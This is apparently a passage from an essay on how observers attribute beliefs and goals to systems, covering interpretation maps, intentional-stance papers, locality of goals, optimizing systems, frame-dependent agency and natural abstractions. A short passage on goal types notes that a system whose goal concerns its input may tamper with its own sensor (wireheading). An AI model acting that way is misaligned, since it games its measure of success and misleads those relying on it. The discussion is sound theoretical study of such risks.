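The controller is a Moore machine. Such a machine has a set of internal states, which here are the possible counts. At each step it receives an input and moves to a new state, which depends on the input and the old state and may also depend on chance. Its output depends only on its current state, so this controller pumps at a count of 2 no matter how it reached that count.

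An interpretation map assigns a belief to each internal state. The belief is a probability distribution over hidden states, which are things the machine doesn't observe directly. Here the hidden state is whether the well has water. If the observer supposes that the controller starts from even odds, Bayes' rule settles the rest. A report of "water" is four times as likely from a well with water (0.8) as from a dry one (0.2), so it multiplies the odds of water by 4, and a report of "dry" divides them by 4. She can therefore read a count of $n$ as odds of $4^n$ to 1:

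$$\psi(\text{water} \mid n) = \frac{4^n}{1 + 4^n}.$$

This gives a probability of 0.50 at a count of 0, 0.80 at 1 and 0.94 at 2. The controller does not store the order or total number of reports, but neither affects the probability at a given count. For example, seven reports of "water" and five of "dry" leave the same count as two of "water", and Bayes' rule gives the same odds in both cases. Virgo and colleagues describe a very similar machine and interpret it as inferring which of two biased coins is producing its inputs.

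Now suppose that a cheaper controller can't count above 2 or below −2. At a count of 2, the map gives water a probability of 0.94. By Bayes' rule, another report of "water" should raise the odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of 0.98, but the count stays at 2, so the belief stays at 0.94.

If the well and the sensor stay as described, the only maps that work for the simpler controller give it beliefs that never change. The odds at 2 would have to stay the same when multiplied by 4, which is possible only if the controller is already certain. But someone who is certain of water stays certain after an imperfect sensor reports "dry", so the controller would have to be certain at 1 as well, and at every other count.

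### The two conditions

To attribute a goal, the observer also needs a decision problem for the machine to be solving. Biehl and Virgo use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent acts on a world whose state it can't see. A POMDP specifies the possible hidden states, actions and inputs, and two further things:

- a model $\kappa(h', i \mid h, a)$, the probability that the world moves to hidden state $h'$ and the agent receives input $i$, given that the world was in state $h$ and the agent took action $a$;
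- a reward $r(h,a)$ for taking action $a$ in hidden state $h$.

The agent has to maximize its total expected reward, with later rewards discounted. Its current belief about the hidden state contains everything useful about the past, so a solution is a rule $\pi^*$ that gives the best action for each belief.

A machine then counts as solving the POMDP, under an interpretation map $\psi$, if it meets two conditions. The first is that its beliefs follow Bayes' rule. If the machine is in state $m$, gives output $\omega(m)$ and receives input $i$, then every state $m'$ that it might enter next must satisfy

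$$\psi(h' \mid m') = \frac{\sum_h \kappa(h', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}{\sum_{h, h''} \kappa(h'', i \mid h, \omega(m))\, \psi(h \mid m)}.$$

The numerator is the probability, according to the attributed model, that the world is now in state $h'$ and the machine received $i$. The denominator is the total probability of receiving $i$. If the denominator is zero, the input is impossible according to the attributed model. Bayes' rule then doesn't define an updated belief, so the condition doesn't apply and the machine may move to any state.

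The second condition is that the machine always takes the best action for the belief it has:

$$\omega(m) = \pi^*(\psi(m)).$$

Suppose the pump controller's reward is 1 for each minute of pumping water, −9 for each minute of running the pump dry, and 0 when the pump is off. Pumping changes neither the well nor the reports, so the best action is the one with the higher expected reward in that minute. At a count of 1, pumping has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so waiting is better. At 2, the expected reward is about 0.41, so pumping is better. Pumping is worthwhile whenever the odds of water are above 9 to 1. The controller meets both conditions. A controller that began pumping at 1 would meet the first but not the second.

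In this example the controller's actions don't affect anything that matters to its later choices. To show that a machine can also meet the conditions in a harder problem, Biehl and Virgo built one from a POMDP that Sondik solved in 1978. In that problem, the actions change both the hidden state and the accuracy of the inputs. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of one of two hidden states.

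### What the observer supplies

The controller contains a count and a rule for the pump, but it doesn't contain the well or any rewards, and it never receives rewards. Biehl and Virgo stress that the hidden states and the goal are part of the interpretation and need to exist only in the mathematical sense. They therefore call the machine and its POMDP together an "agent".

An observer can therefore give the same controller a different model and a different goal. Suppose she thinks the sensor is right only 60% of the time. Each report of "water" now multiplies the odds by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 at a count of 1 and 2.25 to 1 at a count of 2. If the penalty for running the pump dry is 2 instead of 9, pumping is worthwhile when the odds are above 2 to 1, so the controller should again start pumping at a count of 2. The controller may be a cautious agent with a fairly good sensor or a bolder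 one with a poor sensor. Both interpretations meet both conditions, and examining the controller will not show which is right. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether something outside the machine could decide such cases, such as what its designer intended or what evolution selected it for.

The map can also leave out some of what the machine stores. Virgo and colleagues consider a machine that keeps separate tallies of heads and tails, and interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, two heads and no tails give heads a probability of 3/4 on the next toss, while seven heads and five tails give it 8/14, or about 0.57. But an observer can also treat the machine like the pump controller, using only the difference between the tallies. Both states then stand for the same belief, because heads lead by two in each.

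The conditions also don't require the attributed model to be true. If the sensor jams and reports "water" every minute, the count reaches 10 in ten minutes and the attributed odds pass a million to one, so the controller's beliefs are consistent even if the well is dry. Biehl and Virgo count this as an advantage over the original work on the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience that also treats internal states as beliefs. That work derives a system's model from its actual surroundings, so the system can never have the wrong model. But because Biehl and Virgo's conditions don't depend on the surroundings, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it influences the hidden world.

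An observer can also easily find a model for the controller that stops at 2. The hidden state could be the position of a lift in a building with five floors, numbered from −2 to 2, and the two reports could mean that somebody has pressed "up" or "down". The observer then interprets the count as a belief, held with certainty, about which floor the lift is on. When somebody presses "up" on the top floor, the lift stays where it is, so staying at 2 is correct. A similar interpretation exists for any machine whose input and current state determine its next state, because the observer can let the hidden world be a copy of the machine. Such an interpretation doesn't explain anything, even though it meets the first condition perfectly.

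But the same condition is very hard for a machine with any noise to meet. Virgo and colleagues show that, in the finite case, consistency depends only on which changes of state are possible, not how likely they are. If every state can follow every other state after every input, the only consistent interpretations give all the states the same belief. So if a faulty circuit gave the cheaper controller one chance in a billion of jumping to any count after any report, neither the well nor the lift would be a consistent interpretation. Virgo and colleagues suggest that similar conditions could be written for approximate reasoning. Until someone writes them, the test is of little use for a fiddler crab, whose nervous system is noisy and whose running sum of its own steps is only roughly right.

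### Belief and goal in a single state

The two interpretations of the pump controller give it different beliefs and different goals, and these differences compensate for each other. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) therefore attributes beliefs and values together, as a "normative-epistemic state". It also returns to the view from outside, with an observer who knows the system's whole policy but nothing about its mechanism. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), takes the same approach and contains the definitions and proofs. Both papers assume that time moves in steps and that there are finitely many possible actions and inputs.

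To attribute such a state, the observer invents a teleo-environment. This is a world that receives the system's actions and sends back inputs, along with an extra signal, invisible to the system, that marks some steps as successes. The attributed goal is to achieve success at least once. If $S(\pi, \varepsilon)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ ever succeeds in teleo-environment $\varepsilon$, the observer may attribute $\varepsilon$ to the system when

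$$S(\pi, \varepsilon) \ge S(\pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

Every policy meets this condition for some teleo-environment. McGregor and colleagues call one such teleo-environment "doom". Success never occurs in it, so every policy has the same success probability, zero, and is therefore optimal. An observer can attribute doom to a crab, a lectern or a roulette wheel without learning anything about that system.

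An observer learns more if the system's policy is the only optimal one under the attribution, since she can then work out everything the system will do from the attribution alone. McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is the only optimal one under some attribution exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that it always produces the same action after the same history.

A random policy can't qualify because it is never the only best policy. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin to decide whether to go left or right. Its chance of success is the average of the chances of two fixed policies, always going left and always going right. At least one of these must do at least as well as the coin.

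Given a deterministic policy, one can construct a world that tests whether a system follows it. Each step brings a random input and a 3/4 chance of success, but after the system's first departure from the policy, success becomes impossible. A system that follows the policy forever is certain to succeed eventually. One that goes wrong at the first step has a 3/4 chance of ever succeeding, and one that goes wrong at the second has a 15/16 chance, so only the given policy reaches 1.

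This resembles the utility function for the twitching robot, except that the system now loses every later chance of success after a wrong action. McGregor and colleagues take the result as a challenge to the proposal in *Agents and Devices* that one can tell agents from other systems by their behaviour. The challenge is fair to anyone who counts every goal and every imagined world as equally acceptable. But *Agents and Devices* uses priors that favour goals with short descriptions, and a world that tests for one particular policy has to contain a description of that policy.

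The theorem also implies that if a system has at least two possible actions and its teleo-environment picks out a single optimal policy, the system can never become certain that it has succeeded. Once it had nothing left to achieve, any action would be optimal, so the optimal policy would no longer be unique. For example, the goal "reach the burrow" can't determine everything a crab will do if the crab can tell when it has arrived.

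### How the combined states change

An attributed state should also make sense after the system has acted and received a new input. McGregor and colleagues find that it does, but that the natural way to update the state isn't quite Bayes' rule as an outside observer would apply it.

The example of a shipwrecked sailor who wants somebody to hear her distress call illustrates their explanation. With probability 0.9, the coastguard hears her first call and then switches to channel 1. Otherwise it keeps listening on channel 2. She gets no reply either way and can make one more call, which the coastguard will hear only if she picks the channel it is using. She should use channel 2, even though the coastguard is probably on channel 1, because if it is on channel 1, it has already heard her. Using channel 2 raises her overall chance of being heard from 0.9 to 1.

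An observer who sees the sailor choose channel 2 can say that she believes nobody heard the first call. After each step, the observer revises the world attributed to the system, using the system's action and input and assuming that success did not occur, whether or not it did. McGregor and colleagues call this value-laden filtering.

McGregor and colleagues prove that the system's new policy is optimal for the revised world, provided that the history was possible there without a success. The original policy only has to be optimal within some class of policies, as long as that class satisfies a condition. For any two policies in the class and any history that both could produce, the class must also contain the policy that follows the first except after that exact history, when it does what the second would do. The set of all policies satisfies this condition, and so does the set of deterministic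 ones. The condition is probably not necessary, since they also describe a class that violates it and say, without a formal proof, that the result still holds for that class.

The observer can keep ordinary Bayesian updating if she changes the attributed world at the start so that success can occur only once. Every policy has the same chance of success as before, and under the same condition on the class, the system stays optimal when the observer updates only on its actions and inputs. The observer can then say that the sailor thinks somebody has probably heard her but cares only about the case in which nobody has. The two attributions fit the sailor's behaviour equally well but differ in the beliefs they give her.

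The theorem can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle about an absent-minded driver on a motorway with endless identical exits. He wants to leave at the second, but he can't remember whether he has passed any, so he has to turn off with the same probability $p$ at each one. His chance of success is $(1-p)p$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$, so this random policy is the only optimal one for a driver without memory. Once he has passed the first exit, the revised world is one in which he should take the next. A forgetful driver with $p = 0.99$ would now do better than one with $p = 1/2$, so the driver's policy is no longer optimal for the belief that the observer would like to attribute to him.

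They also sketch a case in which the updating fails when the system has several memory states and its best policy involves no chance. This restriction is serious because every real animal and machine has limited memory.

### Choosing among consistent interpretations

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework shows which attributions are permissible but not which are better. Dennett thought that the intentional stance was far more productive for some systems than for others, and the framework does not yet account for this difference. McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits on what a system can remember and compute would explain it. The framework also ignores the form in which a system holds a belief. A person may be sure that a jar holds seven biscuits but not believe that their number squared is 49, although both beliefs describe the same state of the jar. The form might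 matter to an observer predicting how long the person would take to answer a question about the biscuits, or what mistakes she would make.

A consistent interpretation of the pump controller doesn't help an observer predict its behaviour. The rule "Add one for 'water', subtract one for 'dry', and pump from 2" predicts it perfectly and is shorter than the POMDP. Talk of beliefs becomes useful when an engineer has to replace the sensor with one that is right only 70% of the time, because the rule gives her no reason to change the count at which pumping starts. If the controller's purpose is to pump only when the odds of water are above 9 to 1, she should raise that count to 3, because the new sensor gives odds of about 5.4 to 1 at a count of 2 and 12.7 to 1 at a count of 3. Under the other interpretation, where odds of 2 to 1 are enough, she should lower it to 1. To choose between the interpretations,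 she has to find out how reliable the old sensor was and what it costs to run the pump dry, and she can't learn either from the controller.

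## Describing a goal with less than the whole environment, and the choices this requires

The engineer who replaces the pump's sensor has to learn two facts about the world outside the controller and can ignore nearly everything else. Most goals likewise concern only a few features of the environment, so an observer can describe a goal and leave out the rest. But the observer has to choose what to leave out, and that choice can change which goal the system seems to have, or whether it seems to have one.

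### A room in one bit

Suppose an observer divides a room into 100 cells, each at one of ten temperatures from 15 to 24 °C. The room then has $10^{100}$ possible states, so it takes about 332 bits to specify its exact state. If a heating system's goal is to keep the average temperature at or above 21 °C, one bit is enough to record whether it has succeeded.

More generally, let $X$ be the state of the environment and $f(X)$ a summary of it. The summary is enough to describe a goal if success depends on $X$ only through $f(X)$, so that any two states with the same summary are equally good:

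$$f(x) = f(x') \;\Longrightarrow\; U(x) = U(x').$$

This condition is easy to meet because any goal that a system either reaches or misses can be summarized in one bit, which records whether the system has reached it. Someone could toss a coin for each of the room's $10^{100}$ states and count the room as successful whenever it is in a state that came up heads. One bit would still record success, but the rule for working out that bit would be a list of $10^{100}$ tosses. "Average at or above 21" is a small description because both the rule and the answer are short.

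One bit is also too little to run the heating. If an hour of heating raises the average by one degree, the observer has to know the average itself to say whether an hour will be enough. The average has 901 possible values, so recording it takes about 10 bits. If one window is draughty, she also has to know how warm the cells beside it are. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (2021) makes the general point that how good an abstraction is depends on the questions someone asks of it.

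Suppose somebody puts a candle beside the heating system's only sensor. The sensor's cell rises to 24 °C while the other 99 cells stay at 18 °C, so the sensor reads 24 and the average is 18.06. Before that, "keep the room warm" and "keep the reading high" may have fitted the system equally well. Each goal summarizes the room in one bit, and the candle makes the two bits differ.

An ordinary thermostat will switch the heating off when its sensor reads warm, even if the room is cold. This doesn't show that its goal concerns the reading, because a system whose goal was a warm room would do the same if it relied on that sensor. To tell these goals apart, the observer could give the system a second thermometer on the far wall and enough intelligence to use it. A system whose goal is a warm room should then turn the heating back on. She could also give it a way of lighting candles, which a system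 whose only goal is a high reading could use to warm the sensor. A simple thermostat can't use either addition, which fits Dennett's view that its states don't concern heat in particular.

### How far away a goal is

*Locality of goals* proposes measuring a goal by how far from the system one must look to check it, which distinguishes a goal about the reading from a goal about the room. The distance is the radius of the smallest ball around the system that contains everything relevant to the goal, and a smaller radius means a more local goal. The ball is drawn in some model of the world, such as a graph of causes and effects, and if the model includes time, the ball extends into the past and future as well. For example, a robot that wants to twitch as much as possible in the next second has a more local goal than one that wants to do so over the next two seconds.

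A goal can be local in time and still last forever. Someone who always wants to have an ice cream within four hours of the present, before or after, will never be finished with that goal. But a friend could check whether she is meeting it at any given moment by looking at only the eight hours around that moment.

The post also reports a classification by Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, which starts from a boundary around the system. A goal can then depend on any of four things, or on a mixture of them:

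- the environment, as most human goals do;
- the system's input, such as the number on a thermostat's sensor;
- its output, as with a robot that only twitches;
- its internal state, as when a very depressed person wants only to feel better.

These differences matter when designing AI systems because a system with a goal about its input may tamper with its own sensor, which researchers call wireheading. A system with a goal about the environment has less reason to do this, but may damage parts of the environment that its goal doesn't cover.

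One reader raised several objections to measuring distance. Suppose an observer can tell that a system has reached its goal by looking at a memory chip 30 centimetres from it, but the system itself has to consult another chip 200 miles away. The reader thought that the 200 miles should count, because the system may try to exert influence that far away. But then locality depends on how the system checks its goal, which an observer may not know.

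The distance also changes with the state of the world. "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is normally a local goal, but it stops being local if someone moves the room across the continent or cuts it into pieces and sends each to a different galaxy. The reader expected most goals about the environment to have a locality of zero, because almost all of them have some such worst case. A single radius also doesn't reflect how much of the environment a goal involves, so a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as a goal about the whole galaxy.

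The reader also doubted that any goals are about the environment, since a system can check its success only through its inputs, outputs and internal state. This objection is weaker because it confuses what counts as success with how the system finds out about it. In the candle room, a system may have excellent evidence that it has succeeded when it has failed. Defining a goal by $f(X)$ separates the two, since $X$ is the state of the room, not what the system knows about it. This definition also covers the vase example, because a summary can record the state of a vase and nothing else in the galaxy.

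In a reply to the post, Wentworth suggested a connection between summaries and distance. A Markov blanket is a layer of variables around something that carries all of its influence on the outside. If only a summary $f(X)$ gets through the blanket, a goal that concerns only things outside it can depend on $X$ only through $f(X)$. For example, suppose the goal is for some dough to rise in the flat above the heated room. If the room affects the dough only by warming the ceiling, any two arrangements of the 100 cells are equally good for the dough if they warm the ceiling equally.

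Wentworth's post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* defines a good summary of something as one that keeps all the information relevant to things far away from it. For example, someone planning a long drive needs to know which highway to take for the middle leg and roughly when she will arrive, but not where each pothole is.

Physics partly determines how much information travels far. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on an AI safety research podcast, Wentworth describes a result he calls the telephone theorem. It applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours, so information has to pass through one layer after another. Noise destroys most of it on the way. In the limit of a long distance, only information that each layer passes on almost perfectly still matters. Because the theorem concerns this limit, an observer can't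 use it to work out how much information will be left at a particular distance, such as three metres.

### Systems that settle into a target

The dough example still needs a line between the heating system and the rest of the building. Alex Flint's definition of an optimizing system, in *The ground of optimization*, needs no such line, because the system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. Flint defines this as a physically closed system that tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller target set, and continues to do so if someone disturbs it on the way.

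Flint imagines builders sealed in a chamber with food, building materials and a blueprint, who eventually build a house. If someone gets in and knocks down a wall, the builders rebuild it. Billiard balls also come to rest, but nudging one while they are moving changes where they stop. Some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. Flint's definition excludes it because the target set, in which all the water is inside the bottle, is the same size as the set of starting points, since water that is poured out doesn't go back in.

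Another example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It repeatedly changes its estimate $x$ so as to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.001 \times 4x(x^2 - 2).$$

An estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and further steps bring it to 1.414. If someone overwrites it with 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back to 1.414. The basin doesn't include every number, although Flint says that the program recovers from any number. An estimate of −1 goes to −1.414, and an estimate of 30 jumps to about −78 and then grows in magnitude without limit. Flint's definition allows for this, since he accepts that every basin has an edge, but an observer has to find the edge by testing or calculation.

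The definition is most useful for systems that contain no clear agent. A tree grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and even after someone has cut through its trunk. Flint argues that no part of the tree optimizes while another part is optimized. Similarly, a person couldn't earn money without her liver, but it would be odd to say that the liver is trying to earn money. For Flint, the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and there may be no answer to whether a given part of it is the optimizer.

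A robot that pushes a ball to the bottom of a valley is more like an agent in the ordinary sense. If someone puts a barrier in the way, the robot can lift the ball over it, which gravity can't do. But a tiny change to the robot's memory can stop the process, or make the robot take the ball to the top of the hill instead. Flint calls this capacity to be redirected by a small change retargetability. A ball without a robot doesn't have it, and a tree has it only to a small extent, because someone would have to change the DNA in all of its cells at once.

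Flint hopes that starting with whole systems will avoid the difficulties that Demski and Garrabrant found in separating agent from environment. One reviewer of the post doubted this. An agent can steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, so it has to learn, and Flint's definition doesn't mention learning. The reviewer thought the main difficulty of embedded agency was defining learning without separating agent from environment again. A target set also only distinguishes success from failure, whereas a utility function can rank one success above another.

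The definition needs no boundary around an agent, but it still leaves the observer with choices. The target set has to be small, and its relative size depends on how she describes the system. If she counts every arrangement of the 100 cells equally, fewer than one in ten million has an average of 21 °C or more. If she counts the possible averages, 301 out of 901 qualify, about a third. If she records only "warm enough" or "not warm enough", the target is half of the possibilities. So the same heating looks like a powerful optimizer on the first count and an unimpressive one on the others.

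### Utility as description length

Wentworth connected goals to descriptions by showing that, in a world with finitely many states, maximizing a utility function is equivalent to minimizing the average length of a description of the world's state in a suitable code.

An efficient code gives short names to states that it treats as probable. A state with probability $P(x)$ gets a name of $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits. To turn a utility function into a code, the observer invents a model in which $P(x)$ is proportional to $2^{U(x)}$. The length of each name is then

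$$L(x) = \log_2 Z - U(x), \qquad Z = \sum_x 2^{U(x)}.$$

Since $Z$ is the same for every state, a higher utility means a shorter name. Suppose that a room can be in one of four conditions, with these utilities:

| Room | Utility | Probability in the model | Length of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Stifling | 0 | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Cool | 1 | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| Comfortable | 2 | 1/2 | 1 bit |

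If all four conditions are equally likely without heating, the average utility is 0.75 and the average length is 2.25 bits. If the heating makes the room comfortable 80% of the time and cool the rest of the time, the average utility is 1.8 and the average length is 1.2 bits. The two averages always add up to 3, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

The invented model is roughly a picture of the world that the system works towards, rather than a forecast of what the room will do. The match is inexact because a room that is always comfortable has the best possible average length, 1 bit, even though the model gives comfort a probability of only one half. The average length is the sum of how uncertain the room's state is and how far the actual probabilities are from those in the model. In the unheated room, these are 2 bits and 0.25 bits. Minimizing the length is equivalent to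 making the world as similar as possible to the model only if the uncertainty is fixed. Wentworth shows that an observer can always keep the uncertainty fixed by adding variables to the description that the utility function ignores.

The equivalence gives a utility function a more concrete meaning, but it doesn't help to decide which systems have goals, because it holds for any utility function on a finite set of states, including the one that copies out the movements of a twitching robot. The code isn't unique either, since doubling all the utilities in the table would give the four conditions different names without changing the choices of a system that maximized them.

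### Four choices behind an attribution

So far the observer has chosen a summary, a distance, a way of counting states and a code. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that some such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to reach that goal. They argue that an observer must make a separate choice before judging each property, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

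The boundary between agent and environment is the easiest case. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a person holding a stick may treat it as part of herself or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. Someone could also draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only the last few layers. The program's best policy can depend on this choice, because the choice changes its inputs. Abel and colleagues recognize that one might see this as choosing which system to ask about, and their argument doesn't depend on this example.

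To judge whether a system is the source of its own actions, an observer has to choose a set of causal variables. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not. Kenton and colleagues' test checks for roughly this property, and it may identify an agent when the observer uses one plausible set of variables but not another.

Abel and colleagues' argument about goals relies on the fact that any behaviour, even a rock's, fits some goal. To exclude trivial goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help her predict something.

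A system that turns the heating on below 21 °C and off above it seems to adapt, because its output changes with the temperature. But its rule never changes, so one can equally say that it doesn't adapt. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who held that every system is adaptive with respect to something, and that the real question is what it adapts to.

Abel and colleagues claim that different variables give different answers about the source of action in some cases, about adaptation in many systems, and about goals in nearly all systems. They make a good case that an observer always needs a frame, but it doesn't follow that changing the frame always changes the answer. For example, the heating system may have the goal of a warm room in every frame that the building's caretaker would use. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of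 frames, and a proof, to later work.

### The gas that wants to shrink

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) gives a physical version of the argument. A footballer can bring the ball into the goal from almost anywhere on the pitch, so many starting states lead to a few final ones. Someone who sees only the ball in the net can't work out where it started. Samengo describes this narrowing as a fall in entropy, which here measures how many states something might be in. Conversely, she argues, whenever the entropy of some part of the world falls, an observer can describe the final states as that part's goal.

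The basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present always determines the past. Because such a description loses no information about the starting state, it contains no goals on Samengo's account. Goals appear only when an observer leaves something out of the description.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that operates a door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass only from right to left, so eventually all the gas is on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules, and the observer records only which chamber each of them is in. At the start there are $2^{100}$ possibilities, or 100 bits of uncertainty, and at the end there is only one. An observer who watches only the gas can quite accurately describe it as wanting to shrink.

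The 100 bits have moved into the memory of the demon, which had to detect each molecule to know when to open the door. If the observer includes the demon in the system, the entropy stays the same and the goal disappears. Samengo compares observers to tailors because they cut an agent out of the world by deciding where its edges are. She thinks we do this with living things too. A plant seems to build itself every spring because we don't count the dead leaves it drops in autumn as part of the plant.

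A fall in entropy seems too weak a test by itself. A ball that rolls into a valley also ends up at the bottom wherever it started, because friction turns its motion into heat. Samengo accepts that people attribute goals to such systems only when they see no obvious source of the order, or when tracking the source would take too much effort. This lets us exclude the ball, because gravity is a simple explanation, but it makes the attribution of goals depend on what the observer knows, as in Dennett's 1971 essay.

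Samengo also says that the need to predict well limits the observer's freedom. If the demon takes weekends off, "the gas wants to shrink" will be wrong on those days. The observer then has to accept the errors, add an exception for weekends, or look for the demon.

### Whether the choices are arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices in a reference frame arbitrary. This seems right if it means only that the observer has to make them, but it doesn't make every attribution equally good. A woman walking forward through a moving train may have a speed of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and once we specify what her speed is relative to, it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, Samengo's observer can choose to watch only the gas, but whether its entropy then falls isn't up to her. If she watches the gas and the demon together,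 she can't make the entropy of that system fall.

Physics has a rule for converting a speed in one frame into a speed in another, and it identifies facts that are the same in every frame, such as whether the woman reaches the dining car before the train stops. Abel and colleagues have no such rule for agency yet. Without one, two observers who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent may be unable to tell whether they have chosen different frames or one of them has made a mistake.

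Predictive power, which Abel and colleagues mention as one possible principle for choosing a frame, can easily settle some disagreements between frames. If one observer judges the heating system by the room's temperature and another by its sensor's reading, the experiment with the second thermometer can show which of them predicts the system better. Predictive power is less helpful for deciding whether the radiators belong to the agent or to its environment. If a radiator breaks, one observer will say that the agent is damaged and the other that its environment has become harder to heat, but they may agree about every temperature that follows. The caretaker can draw the boundary wherever it helps her decide which part to repair.

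The choice of a standard of success is harder to dismiss as mere convention. Suppose the heating keeps the room between 20.5 and 21.5 °C. It succeeds if the goal is a comfortable room, but keeps failing if the goal is exactly 21 °C. The observer can check which goal better predicts the heating's behaviour when conditions change, but she also has to decide how much accuracy she needs and how much complication she will accept. That decision depends partly on her purposes, as it did when Jones and Brown used different rules to bet on Dennett's dots.

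### Concepts that different observers would share

The observer would have much less freedom if the world itself favoured certain summaries. Wentworth proposes that it does, in what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He explained to AXRP that the hypothesis has three parts: many different kinds of mind in our world will converge on roughly the same abstractions, these are mostly the ones people already use, and they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance.

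The idea would help observers choose boundaries as well as variables. Since no physical barrier separates an agent from its environment, Wentworth suggests that the line between them is the edge of an abstraction. If different observers' summaries of the world would all put a line around the crab, the line isn't just one observer's decision.

His evidence comes partly from how children learn words. A baby can learn what "apple" means from one or two examples, although the number of ways to sort pictures into apples and other things is enormous. So the baby must already treat some groupings as much more likely than others to have a name. This is good evidence that people share a way of dividing up the world, but weaker evidence about other kinds of mind, since babies and their parents have similar brains.

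There is now a theorem about when one observer's concepts must be available to another. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains any connection between the two with hidden variables of their own choosing. Alice wants to know that Bob's variables determine hers, whatever they are. She can be sure of this exactly when her variable $\Lambda$ meets two conditions:

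- mediation: once someone knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$;
- redundancy: someone can work out $\Lambda$ from $X_1$ alone, and also from $X_2$ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas. Either portion is enough to determine the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the details of one portion give no further information about the details of the other.

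The conditions are enough because Bob's variable can't explain everything the two portions have in common while leaving the temperature uncertain. If it left the temperature uncertain, he could still learn the temperature from either portion, so learning about one would tell him something about the other that his variable had not explained. Alice also needs redundancy, because Bob could use the complete state of the first portion as his hidden variable. That state determines Alice's variable only if she can read hers from the first portion alone. The same argument applies to the second portion.

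The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are approximately met, which matters because hardly anything meets them exactly. But it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on what they can observe and how to divide it into parts. Abel and colleagues include both of these choices in a reference frame. Wentworth and Lorell say that a natural latent doesn't always exist.

The heated room shows how this limits the result. If the air is well mixed, its temperature is approximately a natural latent, because a thermometer in either half gives the same reading. Suppose someone divides the room with an insulating wall and heats each half separately, so that the two temperatures are unrelated. The average of the two halves is no longer a natural latent, since neither half reveals it. Bob doesn't need a hidden variable, because there is no connection between the halves to explain. He can still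 calculate the average if asked, but nothing guarantees that he will have the concept. "Keep the average at or above 21 °C" is still a goal that a system could pursue, by heating one half more when the other gets cold.

Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, an agent's goal may depend on a summary that isn't natural. Summaries may also differ with the observer's direction from the system. Wentworth and his interviewer discuss a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Observers in the two beams will summarize the house differently, each keeping exactly the information that reaches them.

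It is also unclear how many kinds of mind the hypothesis covers. *Abstractions are not Natural* criticizes the claim that a wide variety of cognitive systems will converge. *Natural Abstractions*, a review by Chan, Lang and Jenner, separates this claim from the claim that the mathematics of redundant information describes the shared abstractions, and criticizes the progress of the research. Wentworth told AXRP that his mathematics didn't yet address which agents would share abstractions. His example of the bacterium *E. coli* shows the difficulty. The bacterium finds food by tracking whether the sugar concentration around it is rising. If it is, the bacterium keeps swimming, and if not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. A biologist uses the same abstraction to predict where the bacterium will go, but she also has thousands of others that the bacterium has no use for.

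## Goals in the agent's own concepts

Suppose a woman keeps a heater on in an empty spare room because she believes her grandmother's ghost lives there and feels the cold. Her neighbour, who doesn't believe in ghosts, says she wants the room at 21 °C. This predicts her behaviour well until she hears a creak in the attic, decides the ghost has moved, and carries the heater upstairs. No summary of the room could have included what she cared about, because the ghost exists only in her beliefs.

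On an agent-internal account, the goal is in that picture, or in whatever else inside her produces the behaviour. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what must be inside an agent for her to have a goal.

### Three accounts of an inner goal

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the most mechanical account. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. One example is a chess program that lists its possible moves, scores the position after each and plays the best one. An engineer can find the program's goal by reading its scoring rule.

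Richard Ngo calls this definition a promising start in *AGI safety from first principles*, but he asks what a human brain represents explicitly, if anything. He also objects that it doesn't separate planners such as humans from gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, which only improves a solution by small local steps. Ngo instead lists six abilities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree:

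- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: effects that are far away or far in the future can change its choice;
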